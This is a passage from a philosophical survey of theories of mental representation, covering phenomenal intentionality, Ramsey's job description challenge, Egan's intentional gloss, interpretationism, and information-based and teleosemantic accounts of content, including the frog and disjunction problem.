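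Bordini takes his evidence from a thought experiment by the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. In it, someone places a brain exactly like Kriegel's in a vat at the moment he is born and connects it to a machine that stimulates it at random. In one of the many possible worlds like this, the random stimulation happens to match everything Kriegel's own brain has received over his life. The two streams of consciousness are indistinguishable from the inside. Whenever the machine is in a certain state, S1, the brain in the vat has an experience just like the one Kriegel has when he sees an apple.

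Kriegel says the question of what this experience represents has two legitimate answers. The experience represents an apple, or at least something that looks like one, in the sense that this is what it presents to its subject, just as his own experience does. He calls this subjective representation. It also represents the machine's state S1, in the sense that S1 reliably causes it, which he calls objective representation. He argues that each kind can vary while the other stays the same, and that each can occur without the other.

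Existing theories that explain representation by causes, information or biological function seem to Bordini to fit objective representation but not subjective representation. He concludes that there is now some reason to think that conscious states represent intrinsically, and that his own methodological rule therefore no longer supports Putnam's premise. An opponent could deny that subjective representation exists or try to explain it in objective terms, but Bordini thinks the burden of proof is now on the opponent.

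The two brains match by coincidence. If the brain in the vat represents something apple-like, it does so despite an accidental origin, as intrinsic representation would allow.

However, the thought experiment stipulates only that the two experiences are alike. Two fuel gauges can have their needles in the same position when one is connected to a full tank and the other to a motor that turns at random, but we wouldn't say that both needles represent a full tank. A defender of Kriegel will answer that an experience, unlike a needle, presents something to its subject regardless of what caused it. This is plausible, but it is close to what the thought experiment was meant to establish.

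Bordini thinks that part of the question of aboutness remains even if he is right about subjective representation. People use their thoughts to find food and avoid traffic, and it is hard to see how they could succeed if nothing connected those thoughts with actual food and traffic. A theory of aboutness has to address this connection, even if it treats how things seem as intrinsic.

### Phenomenal intentionality

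Phenomenal intentionality is aboutness that a mental state has because of what it is like to be in that state. Phenomenal intentionality theory is the main recent view on which some states represent intrinsically. Its defenders include Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici. Its rivals are tracking theories, which explain aboutness by causal or similar relations between mental states and the environment.

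According to Ott's *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation* (2016), defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that what an experience is like fixes at least some aboutness, that this aboutness doesn't come from any other kind, and that it depends on nothing outside the subject. A person and a brain in a vat with the same experiences would therefore share it. Defenders disagree about how far it extends. Terence Horgan and John Tienson believe that there is something it is like to think any thought, even that 2 + 2 = 4, and that this determines what the thought is about. Others allow this kind of aboutness only for perception and suppose that more sophisticated thoughts get theirs from perception.

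Kriegel takes an argument from Charles Siewert. Suppose you have an experience as of something square. If nothing around you is square, the experience is inaccurate. It seems you don't need to know what caused the experience to see what would make it inaccurate, because what the experience is like already settles this. And anything that can be accurate or inaccurate represents something.

A character in Bourget and Mendelovici's dialogue argues that aboutness is not a relation to ordinary objects. Being taller than something, being within two metres of it and even being caused by it are relations, but none of them brings the thing before the mind. What we think about, by contrast, affects our experience, further thoughts and behaviour. A tracking theorist can reply that the state in the head produces these effects, so the distant object doesn't have to be in the mind to play a part in what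 the state represents.

Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, suggest that a commitment to naturalism may favour phenomenal theories over tracking theories, even though phenomenal theories might look less scientific because their defenders don't usually try to explain consciousness in physical terms. In a later paper they argue that naturalistic explanations of aboutness have made little progress. Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, disagrees and points to mechanistic accounts of representation that researchers are developing from neuroscience. He agrees, though, that any account of *conscious* aboutness will have to involve consciousness.

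### How does experience reach the world?

Ott thinks the phenomenal view may explain why an experience is about anything at all, but not why it is about one thing rather than another. He imagines Jane resting her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall, and asks why what she feels represents the boulder and not the waterfall.

A tracking theorist can explain why the feeling is about the boulder by saying that the boulder caused it. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality can't use this explanation, because they hold that what an experience is like fixes what it is about, and almost any state could have almost any cause. They need an *internal* relation, which holds only because of what the two things are like in themselves. Having more mass than something is an internal relation, but weighing more is not, since weight depends on the surroundings. Ott admits that an internal link between minds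 and distant objects sounds like the kind of view Putnam derided as magical.

Defenders could respond that an experience represents a situation just by being true of it. Ott objects that this can't account for error. Suppose Jane takes a bare boulder to be mossy. She has a false belief about the boulder, but if representing something were the same as being true of it, her belief would have no connection with the boulder.

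Ott concludes that only resemblance can explain how an experience is about its object. On his view, when Jane looks at a black cube, her experience contains a shape that resembles the cube's. He concedes that it is largely unclear how an experience could have a shape. He mentions an alternative, in which relations among points in her visual experience mirror relations among parts of the cube.

Ott accepts the point of the ant case, that resemblance isn't enough for representation. He uses resemblance to explain only *which* thing a state represents, once something else has made the state a representation. That something else might be consciousness, or the orderly way experiences change as a person moves around and explores. A cube resembles Jane's experience but doesn't represent it, because the cube isn't a representation of anything.

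But it is also hard to pick out one thing by resemblance, as the example of the actor made up to play Churchill showed. Jane's experience resembles every black cube. Ott replies that she also experiences the floor, the light and the rest of the scene over several minutes, and that very few places will match all of this. That leaves fewer candidates, but there may still be more than one. A guest who wakes in a hotel room might have an experience that fits the room next door equally well, down to the view from the window. It seems clear that the guest is seeing only one of the rooms, and the obvious explanation is that light from only that room is reaching the guest's eyes. Ott accepts that any view based on what a subject can tell from the inside will leave some of this vagueness.

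Ott's account also differs from Crane's on chance matches. If Jane hallucinates a scene that happens to match her surroundings, Ott says that she doesn't misrepresent them, although we might still refuse to call the experience veridical because the surroundings didn't cause it. An experience could then represent its surroundings correctly by accident, which Crane would deny, as he did for the hallucinated tower. Ott argues only that if phenomenal intentionality exists, it must work through resemblance, and he invites readers who find this absurd to reject phenomenal intentionality.

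### Systems without experience

The implications for a system without experience depend on how much aboutness comes from experience. If all original aboutness comes from experience, such a system has none, however complex its inner states are and however well they match the world. Its states could still have derived aboutness, as a printed page does, because conscious people make or use them.

Galen Strawson holds a view of this strong kind. He argues that if we allow aboutness without conscious experience, we will have to attribute it to almost everything, including subatomic particles, and each thing will be about far too much, perhaps infinitely much. This is a serious problem for the view that every effect is about its cause, but less so for theories with stricter conditions, which may exclude particles without requiring experience.

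Unconscious beliefs make the strong view harder to accept. A person in dreamless sleep still seems to believe that Paris is in France. Defenders might say that such beliefs get their aboutness from conscious thoughts, or that they aren't about anything until they become conscious. Crane takes the more moderate position that unconscious beliefs represent the world, but less determinately than conscious ones. Majeed describes and criticises this position in *The Relationship Between Conscious and Unconscious Intentionality*. Even if unconscious beliefs have aboutness of their own, a defender could insist that only a creature that is sometimes conscious can have them.

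On the weaker view, only some aboutness comes from experience. Ott takes no position on whether all of it does. In Kriegel's terms, a system without experience would lack subjective representation, but it might still have objective representation if its states were connected to the world in the right way. A language model without experience could then have states that are about things in the objective sense, whereas on the strong view it could have no original aboutness.

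Phenomenal intentionality leaves open whether any language model has experience. Even if one did, not every kind of experience would be enough for original aboutness. If running a model produced only a faint, unvarying sensation like a hum, that sensation wouldn't give the model's sentences about Paris original aboutness, because it would be the same whatever the sentences were about.

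## What must a state do to count as a representation at all?

A system without experience can represent things only if something other than experience connects its states to the world. But such connections are everywhere. The number of rings in a tree trunk depends on the tree's age, and the warmth of a stone depends on the sun. In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) asks what role a state must play inside a system to give us good reason to call it a representation. He argues that many of the states that brain scientists and AI researchers call representations do not play such a role.

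### The job description challenge

Ramsey calls this demand the "job description challenge" and separates it from the question of what gives a representation its content. Suppose a fishmonger wraps a cod in an old map of London. The map still shows London, but this doesn't help it wrap the fish, since a blank sheet would work just as well. Similarly, a theorist might pair a brain state with something in the world and still have to explain how the pairing helps the brain do anything. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, notes that philosophers spent most of thirty years trying to reduce content to non-mental facts and somewhat neglected the question of what content explains.

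In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey imagines a purely mechanical account of some mental ability. Any such account will include inner states that respond to inputs and affect what happens next. If that is enough for representation, nobody could even describe a mind that works without representations, and the claim that minds use them would stop being an interesting hypothesis. Ramsey thinks theorists of neural networks have held on to representations much as Copernicus held on to the solid spheres of Ptolemy's astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, the spheres kept the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Copernicus kept the spheres, although in his system the Earth turned and the stars no longer needed anything to hold them together.

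Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018) explains that, on Ramsey's account, people rely on this notion when they attribute representations to brain cells that respond to edges, to cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and even to the mechanism that detects prey in a Venus flytrap. But the firing pin of a gun fits the notion too. The pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, so it would represent that someone has pulled the trigger. By the same reasoning, as *Representation Re-construed* points out, rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

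Ramsey finds these results absurd. The pin passes on a push, and its mass, position and speed explain everything it does. Adding that the pin stands for the trigger would explain nothing more. He calls such parts relay circuits or causal mediators, and he thinks many supposed representations in the brain fit the same description. According to a review by the philosopher Mark Sprevak, Ramsey believes that scientists could talk about relays instead of representations and carry on much as before.

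One might answer that a frog's cells, unlike rust, have the function of indicating something. Fred Dretske held that a state becomes a representation when a system recruits it *because* of what it indicates. But gunsmiths put firing pins in guns because the pins move when someone pulls the trigger, and that alone is no reason to think that the pins represent anything.

### A map that steers

Ramsey thinks that maps and other models do meet the challenge. He compares two driverless cars that must get through an S-shaped bend. The first has rods that stick out towards the walls, and when a wall pushes a rod inwards, the steering wheel turns the other way. The second has a rudder inside it that moves along a groove shaped like the bend, and the front wheels turn with the rudder.

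Both cars get through. In the first, each rod is a relay between the wall and the steering wheel, like a firing pin. In the second, nothing in the road pushes the rudder. To explain why the second car turns left just where the road does, we have to mention that the groove matches the road. On a road with a different bend, this car will crash even though every part is working properly, and the natural explanation is that it was steering by the wrong map.

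*Representations gone mental* (Morgan, 2013) describes "structural representations" of this sort as internal models of distant systems. Ramsey finds them in theories that explain thinking as manipulating explicit symbols, but mostly not in theories based on neural networks. He is criticizing the explanations that neural network theories give, which leaves open whether a particular network contains a model.

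If the groove were just a crack in a block of wood that happened to match the bend, the car would still get through, and the match would explain its success in the same way. If a state's job is simply what it does, a state that arose by accident can do that job. On this account, the accidental map of London lying unseen on a beach is not a representation because nothing uses it to steer, and it would fail even if someone had drawn it deliberately. But as with that map, a chance match gives no reason to expect another on the next road. And if a part's job is what it is *for*, the crack may have no job. Ramsey spends little time on cases like this, and complains that puzzles about spontaneously generated "swamp-men" have been of little use to scientists.

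### Representations in plants

Another response is to accept that simple detectors represent. Hardly anyone wants to include firing pins, so defenders usually look for a restriction. Akagi finds the firing-pin argument compelling but doesn't conclude that scientists have a bad notion of representation. He proposes an "Organism-Receptor" account, which keeps some of Dretske's emphasis on function. Ward (2026) proposes that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can help bring about its outcome through different sorts of behaviour. A rat's state might direct it to some food by running, swimming or climbing, depending on what is in the way. The firing pin fails this test because it can only strike the cartridge.

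Any standard that counts the states of simple detectors as representations will probably count some states of plants too. Tyler Burge proposed a stricter standard in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He argued that perceiving takes more than responding to stimulation. A perceiver can pick out the same feature of the world even when the stimulus changes. For example, a page looks white in both sunlight and shade, although it sends very different amounts of light to the eye. Perceptual states like this can be accurate or inaccurate without anyone assigning them a meaning, and Burge thought representational minds begin with them.

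The objection is that plants have states like this too. Thale cress, a relative of mustard, has an internal clock that keeps running in the dark. The plant uses it to raise its chemical defences when insects usually feed. If the clock gets out of step with the day, the defences go up at the wrong time. It seems natural to say that the clock is then wrong about the time. Nobody gave it that content, yet few people think cress has a mind. Burge could reply that a plant doesn't do the right kind of processing, but he understands computation so broadly that a plant's chemistry might qualify.

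The clock is also more than a detector. It runs ahead of the events it helps the plant prepare for, which makes it more like the groove than the firing pin. So plants may pass Ramsey's test as well, and requiring models instead of detectors doesn't exclude them. This is a serious problem for anyone who, like Brentano, wants aboutness to be the mark of the mental. It is less of a problem for a theory of representation, whose defenders can accept that some things without minds have representations.

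On the bare receptor notion, a detector's origin doesn't matter. If lightning fuses some wires in a scrapyard so that a lamp lights whenever it rains, the lamp represents rain from the first shower onwards. On Dretske's version, it represents nothing until some system recruits it because it lights in the rain. If the lamp only flickers once during a storm, the flicker isn't a representation on either version, because one coincidence isn't a reliable connection.

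### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, thinks theorists add content to their explanations to make them easier to follow. One of her examples is a mechanism in David Marr's theory of early vision that filters the image on the retina. It computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image, G is a function that blurs it slightly, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. The result passes through zero where the brightness changes sharply.

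The mechanism would compute the same function inside an ear, in a brain in a vat, or on a planet where light behaved differently. Egan therefore says that its states have *mathematical* content essentially, because describing something as computing a function means treating its inputs and outputs as standing for numbers. Their *cognitive* content, that they represent the edges of objects, is not essential. Theorists add it because they want to explain how people see their surroundings, and on Earth sharp changes in brightness often mark the edges of objects.

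Another example is reaching for a cup. On one theory, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the cup's. If the hand is at (10, 20) and the cup is at (40, 25), the hand has to move by the difference, (30, 5). A sailor could use the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure, so the subtraction by itself is not specifically about hands or ships.

Egan also imagines two identical visual mechanisms on different planets. On Earth the mechanism's states vary with edges, but on the other planet light behaves differently and they vary with shadows. An author who wanted to sell one textbook on both planets could write that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Nothing in nature would make this description worse than "edge", but readers on Earth would find it much less helpful. Egan concludes that cognitive content belongs to an "intentional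 gloss" on the theory and not to the theory itself.

The gloss is not arbitrary, because the system must use its states in ways that help with the task. The gloss also allows for error. In dim light, the mechanism may respond to a shadow as it usually does to an edge. We can then say that it misrepresents the shadow as an edge, even though it is computing its function correctly.

Egan also discusses a proposal by Terence Horgan and George Graham that conscious experience fixes the contents of unconscious states. She replies that the mathematical description would be the same for a machine with no experience. And when scientists concluded that desert ants represent their own position, they relied on where the ants went and the errors they made, and their theory made no use of what it is like to be an ant.

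A device that came together by chance would have mathematical content as soon as it computed anything. Egan's conditions for cognitive content don't require a history either, so if the device helped some creature to see, a theorist could describe its states as representing edges.

But the theorist's own thoughts are about edges, and if their content is also only a gloss, someone else has to supply it. The same regress arose for the artist's intention to draw Churchill. Egan doesn't claim to reduce aboutness to something else. She treats the human ability to represent as the thing to be explained, and says that finding more of the same mysterious property inside the mechanism would be no progress. Her account is therefore more convincing as a description of what scientists do than as an explanation of original aboutness.

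Knoll accepts that talk of content is sometimes a figure of speech, as when people say that lightning wants to reach the ground. But he argues that talk of content is indispensable for processes in which almost anything a system has learned might change its conclusion. For example, a person might stop believing that the bank is open after noticing a flag, reading about a strike or remembering a saint's day. These causes have little in common physically, and the obvious way to group them is by what they indicate about the bank.

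### The best interpretation

Ramsey looks for inner parts that function as representations, whereas interpretationists start with the whole system and hold that it has the contentful states that best make sense of its behaviour. Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. An opponent who knows nothing about its circuits can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so predict that it will protect its queen. If such predictions keep succeeding, Dennett thinks there is no further question about whether the computer *really* has these beliefs and desires. This view need not attribute beliefs to the firing pin, because anyone who understands levers can predict what it will do without treating it as a believer.

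Donald Davidson developed a similar view about language. He imagined an interpreter trying to work out what speakers of an unknown language mean from what they say and when they say it. The interpreter needs to know what the speakers believe to discover what they mean, and vice versa, and so has to begin by assuming that the speakers' beliefs are mostly true. Davidson thought that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what the speakers mean.

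Ned Block raised a well-known objection by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length in a table and looks each one up. The table would be far too large to build, but a machine that had one would talk like an intelligent person. If it would still have no thoughts, then whether a system has thoughts depends on what happens inside it as well as on how it behaves.

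Interpretationism seems to allow a machine to have content even if it came about by accident, as long as its success isn't just luck. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard assembled a machine that consistently played good chess. An opponent could interpret its moves as easily as those of a machine from a shop. But if a device picked moves at random and won once by luck, anyone who assumed that it wanted to win would be wrong about the next game.

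Dennett and Davidson themselves were less permissive, because both made content depend on history as well as on the best interpretation. Dennett denied that the stray drinks machine's response to its first balboa in Panama meant anything, although a customer could easily interpret the machine as recognising the coin. Davidson thought that what people's words mean depends partly on what caused them to learn those words.

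### Three concepts of representation

Some of the people who disagree here may be talking about different things. In *Use and usability* (2026), Baker, Lange and colleagues compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" and distinguish three levels.

At the first level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Much work in machine learning uses this concept. At the second level, the information also has to be useful for the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could identify the object. At the third level, the system must actually use the state. Neuroscientists have evidence of this for a brain area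 called MT, because interfering with it changes monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots is moving.

The paper doesn't rank the levels, because different research projects need different concepts. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they think about representation at a higher level than the one they publish at, and none said the reverse.

This classification removes some apparent conflicts. A computer scientist who says that a layer of a network represents its input is often making only a first-level claim, which Ramsey needn't deny. But the classification doesn't solve his problem. A firing pin carries information about the trigger in a form that the next part of the gun can use, and the gun does use it. Baker and colleagues exclude the firing pin only because their paper is about agents with goals. They also recognise that having an effect isn't enough,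 since a stroke might change how a frog catches prey without having any content about prey.

A state that matches an object once by chance fails even at the first level, because a state must depend statistically on what it represents. A mechanism that arose by chance and then worked reliably could pass at all three levels, though some researchers would exclude it because they also require a history of selection at the third.

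### Do theories of representation presuppose it?

Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task, so "use" doesn't require a little person inside the system who reads its representations. Wu (2026) sees a deeper problem, arguing in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that the main theories of representation can't explain how a physical system first comes to represent anything, because each starts with a system that already does.

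The charge is fair against Fodor's language of thought, since the theory doesn't explain how inner sentences first arose. Fodor argued that if people learn a concept by testing hypotheses about it, they must already have the concept to state the hypotheses. Wu makes a similar point about theories that say the brain constantly predicts its input. If the brain's first expectations are already about the world, they can't explain how anything came to be about the world.

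Wu's case against teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on function, is weaker. Wu grants that natural selection doesn't involve representation, but argues that selection can give a state content only if the organism already uses the state as a guide. That use would need an explanation, and so would whatever made it possible.

Suppose a cell contains a molecule whose level rises in bright light. A chance mutation makes the molecule affect how the cell's tail beats, so that the cell tends to swim towards the light. The cell feeds on light, so it leaves more descendants than its neighbours. After many generations, the link between molecule and tail is widespread because it brought cells to the light. A defender of teleosemantics can say that the molecule's level now represents the light. Nothing earlier in the story represented anything, and the cell "used" the molecule only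 in the sense that the molecule affected its tail.

Wu anticipates an answer of this kind and replies that a physical description doesn't yet explain why a state *counts* as a representation. The defender can say that representing consists in having this sort of selected role, just as being water consists in being H₂O. Critics may reject that claim, perhaps because the molecule's role seems too much like a firing pin's. But that is Ramsey's objection that the theory counts too many things as representations, which is different from the charge that it presupposes representation.

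Wu also requires a representation to be able to fail in a way that the system's own organisation registers as a failure. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet may never register any mistake, yet many defenders of teleosemantics would say that it misrepresented the pellet as food. They can fairly object that Wu asks them to explain more than they set out to.

Wu calls language models the first systems to perform well on cognitive tasks without clearly having made the transition to representing. The paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models did worse when familiar statistical patterns no longer matched the logic of a task. These studies tested older models, and Wu doesn't claim they prove that the models lack representations. If the account of the cell is right, a system that has never represented anything can begin to do so, so a defender of teleosemantics can ask whether training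 could produce representations in a network, as selection did in the cell.

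## What fixes which thing a representation is about?

Suppose the molecule in the light-seeking cell has come to represent something. Why does it represent light, rather than the surface of the pond, where the light is brightest, or the chemical reaction that light sets off inside the cell? The molecule's level rises and falls with all of these. Philosophers have looked for an answer in the information a state carries, its function and the relations it mirrors. Recent theories often combine these ideas.

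### Information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* begins the modern history of causal theories with a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. The entry uses the example of a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both sisters, but it is a photograph of Judy, apparently because she played the right part in producing it. By the same test, the ant's line isn't a picture of Churchill, because he had nothing to do with its shape.

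But a state can have many causes. A blow to the head or a dose of LSD might make someone think of a dog, and the thought wouldn't be about the blow or the drug. In 1981 Fred Dretske started from information instead. On his definition, a state R indicates that C is the case if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. The connection can be local. If doorbells in a neighbourhood ring only when a visitor presses them, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began to ring them, a ring would no longer indicate that someone is there.

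Dretske adds that the connection can't be merely coincidental. A coffee stain with the outline of Ireland carries no information about Ireland, because the stain would have looked the same if the Irish coast had been different. Information theories therefore exclude accidental matches by requiring something, such as a law of nature or a stable local arrangement, that makes the state depend on what it is about.

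### The frog and the disjunction problem

Frogs flick out their tongues at almost anything small and dark that moves past them. Imagine a cell in a frog's visual system that fires for 95% of the flies that go by and for 80% of the pellets that an experimenter throws. Suppose too that 90% of the passing specks are flies and the rest are pellets. Out of 1,000 specks, 900 are flies, which make the cell fire 855 times, and 100 are pellets, which make it fire 80 times. When the cell fires, then, the probability that a fly is there is about 0.91:

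(0.95 × 0.90) / (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 0.91

This makes the firing good evidence of a fly, but Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so at 0.91 the firing doesn't indicate a fly. If only flies and pellets set the cell off, the firing does indicate that *a fly or a pellet* is there. And if that is what it represents, a frog that snaps at a pellet hasn't made a mistake.

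Fodor's disjunction problem (a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it) affects any theory on which a state is about whatever regularly causes it. If someone mistakes a fox for a dog in bad light, we want to say that the thought is about a dog and is wrong. But foxes in bad light also cause such thoughts, so the theory seems to imply that the thought is about a dog-or-fox and is right. In the same way, the theory would count every apparent error as a correct representation of something broader.

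Lowering the required probability to 0.9 doesn't help. "Fly" would then qualify, but so would "fly or pellet", which is always at least as probable because every fly is also a fly or a pellet. The content would also depend on how many pellets there were. If the experimenter threw as many pellets as there were flies, the probability of a fly would fall to about 0.54, and the cell would stop representing flies even though nothing in the frog had changed.

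Stampe proposed counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. In good light and at close range, people don't confuse foxes with dogs. But the question "What kind of animal is Fido?" can make someone think of a dog under normal conditions, and the thought isn't about the question. The thinker has made no mistake, so the disjunction problem isn't limited to cases of error. To apply the proposal to the frog, we would also need a reason to call pellets abnormal that didn't already assume the cell was about flies.

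Fodor's own solution is that a thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. Dogs, foxes and questions about Fido can all make a person think "dog", but foxes do so only because dogs do. If dogs didn't make her think "dog", foxes that looked like dogs wouldn't either. But if she learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still make her think "dog". Fodor calls this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. Lancaster University's course notes on the theory, *Fodor*, explain that he wanted to account for "robustness", the fact that a thought of a cow still means *cow* when something else brings it to mind.

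The dependence holds between laws, which *Fodor on causes of mentalese symbols* calls "nomic relations", so a single chance match can't give a state content. But a law linking dogs to a brain state might hold however the brain came about, so the theory in this form doesn't rule out content in a brain that arose by accident.

The theory works less well for the frog. If a breeder produced large, white flies, they would no longer set off the cell, but pellets still would, so the pellets' power to make the cell fire doesn't depend on the flies' power to do so. Both seem to depend on the cell's response to small, dark, moving things. The theory would then suggest that the firing represents something small, dark and moving, a description that also fits a pellet.

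Critics have also objected that Fodor's theory begs the question. We readily agree that foxes make a person think "dog" only because dogs do, but perhaps we agree because we already know that the thought is about dogs. Fodor needs this dependence to hold for a reason that doesn't involve meaning. The way the person learned to recognise dogs might be such a reason, but it is not obvious that there is a similar one for every thought.

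### What the cell is for

Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even when it fails to perform that function. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" no longer indicates how much fuel is in the tank, but indicating this is still its function, which is why it counts as wrong.

The gauge gets its function from people. To explain original aboutness, a theory needs functions that don't come from anyone's intentions, and teleosemantic theories usually base them on selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's 1991 definition. Roughly, an organ's function is whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour those organs. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped, so only the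 pumping is its function. Several philosophers hold that learning can also confer functions, when an animal keeps a response because of what the response achieved.

The fact that a thing persists because of an effect isn't enough to make that effect its function. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lasts because it lets the current run through him, but that isn't what the grip is for. An early definition by Larry Wright implied that it was, and Wright later amended the definition. Most other theorists of this kind require selection rather than mere persistence.

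This account allows an organ to have a function it can't perform. A diseased pineal gland may release no melatonin, but releasing melatonin is still its function, because earlier pineal glands were selected for releasing it. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers this possibility quite important. Teleosemantics explains error in the same way. If the frog's cell has the function of signalling food, then it fails when it fires at a pellet, in the same sense that the gland fails. The standard comes from what the cell's predecessors did, so it doesn't change when the cell fails.

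A mechanism may also perform its function only rarely. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few do. Suppose that seeds were always drifting past the frog's ancestors and only one firing in five brought them a fly. Natural selection could still have favoured the cell, because each fly fed the frog and each wasted snap did it little harm. So the cell could represent food even though no food was there most of the times it fired, which would be impossible on Dretske's original definition.

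Teleosemantics excludes accidents by requiring that the match between a representation and its object helped explain why the mechanism producing the representation exists or has lasted. If a mutation gives one frog the first cell that responds to flies, the cell's first firing isn't yet about anything, even if a fly is there. Many people find this requirement harder to accept when it is applied to an accidental duplicate of a person.

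It is harder to say *what* the cell has the function of signalling. Fodor argues in *Against Darwinism* that if all and only the "ambient black nuisances" around a frog are flies, then selecting a mechanism that catches flies also selects one that catches black nuisances, so selection can't distinguish between them. The usual reply is that we should ask which property helped to *cause* the mechanism's success, as we did with the heart. *Darwin and Disjunction* argues instead that a representational state solves an animal's problem only under some descriptions, and that foraging theory, the study of how animals search for food, relies on such descriptions. A hungry frog solves its problem by finding something to eat, and finding a black speck helps only if the speck is edible.

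But in the frog's case, both properties helped. The cell responded to small, dark, moving things, and this is how the frog got food. Neither effect is a by-product like the heart's thumping. Neander's example is an antelope gene that alters the shape of haemoglobin. The blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can climb to higher ground, where it finds better pasture, stays healthier and leaves more offspring. The gene spread because of all these effects, so we can't tell from its history alone which of them is its function.

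Dretske faced a version of this problem. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and lead them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this looks like one if the magnets are supposed to signal a lack of oxygen. But if they are supposed to signal the direction of the local magnetic field, the bacteria made no mistake. Dretske decided that determinate content requires a creature that can learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing, because then no fixed list of nearby signals would cover every way. Barry Loewer objected that the creature stops learning when it dies, so the list is eventually complete.

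### Food, or something small and dark?

Ruth Millikan and Neander choose different links in the frog's chain. Millikan treats every representation as a message between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which acts on it. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer, and the diving beavers are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue consumes it.

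Millikan finds a signal's content by looking at past occasions when consumers of such signals did what natural selection preserved them for doing. The content is the condition that the signal had to match for them to succeed in their usual way. Diving helped beavers when danger was present, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. Snapping helped frogs when it got food into their stomachs, so the cell's firing means that there is *frog food* here now, not that there is a fly, since a moth would have fed the frog just as well.

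*Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees, those that hear the eagle call look up, and those that hear the snake call look down. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

Critics say that this method puts too much into the content. A snap did the frog good only if oxygen and gravity were present, the fly was uninfected and no hungry crow was nearby, so the method seems to include all these conditions in what the firing means. Several interpreters reply that a signal's content includes only conditions specific to that signal, which rules out oxygen and gravity because they are present whether or not the cell fires. The absence of crows and infection isn't constant, so it needs a different answer. A later revision of the Stanford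 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that Millikan's more recent work puts more emphasis on the producer, partly to meet objections that have proved hard to answer.

Neander starts with the system that produces the representation. She argues that a sensory system can have the function of *responding* to something, which means being caused by it to do something else. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, summarises her view as the claim that a simple state, R, represents F if and only if being caused by F is R's function. Nothing in the frog's eye or brain responds to nutritional value, so natural selection can't have favoured the visual system for responding to it. Selection favoured the system for responding to a certain size, shade and movement, so on her view the frog represents something small, dark and moving.

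She adds a condition to explain why the frog represents a thing in front of it rather than the light in its eyes. Natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

Of the 935 firings in the example, Millikan would count the 80 caused by pellets as errors, and Neander would not. Neander's theory still allows for error, since a frog with damage to a brain area called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are the wrong sort of thing on both accounts. Each theory also picks out content that suits a certain kind of explanation. An explanation of why frogs with this cell survived will mention food, while an explanation of how the frog's brain finds its target will mention size, shade and movement. Neander thinks that vision scientists seek the second kind of explanation,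 and that brains represent the visible features of a thing before any invisible ones.

Paul Pietroski invented a case against Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation puts some of them into a brain state, B, whenever they see red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, B represents a place free of snorf. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would run eagerly towards it. They may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one.

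Millikan accepts the consequence that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise, she says, a tortoise could never represent something as food, because being nutritious is invisible and can't cause a sensory state. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red flowers. But a view of the sunrise is reason enough to climb a hill, and the flag suggests that the kimu follow red wherever it leads them. On Neander's theory, B represents red, which seems the more natural description of what the kimu see.

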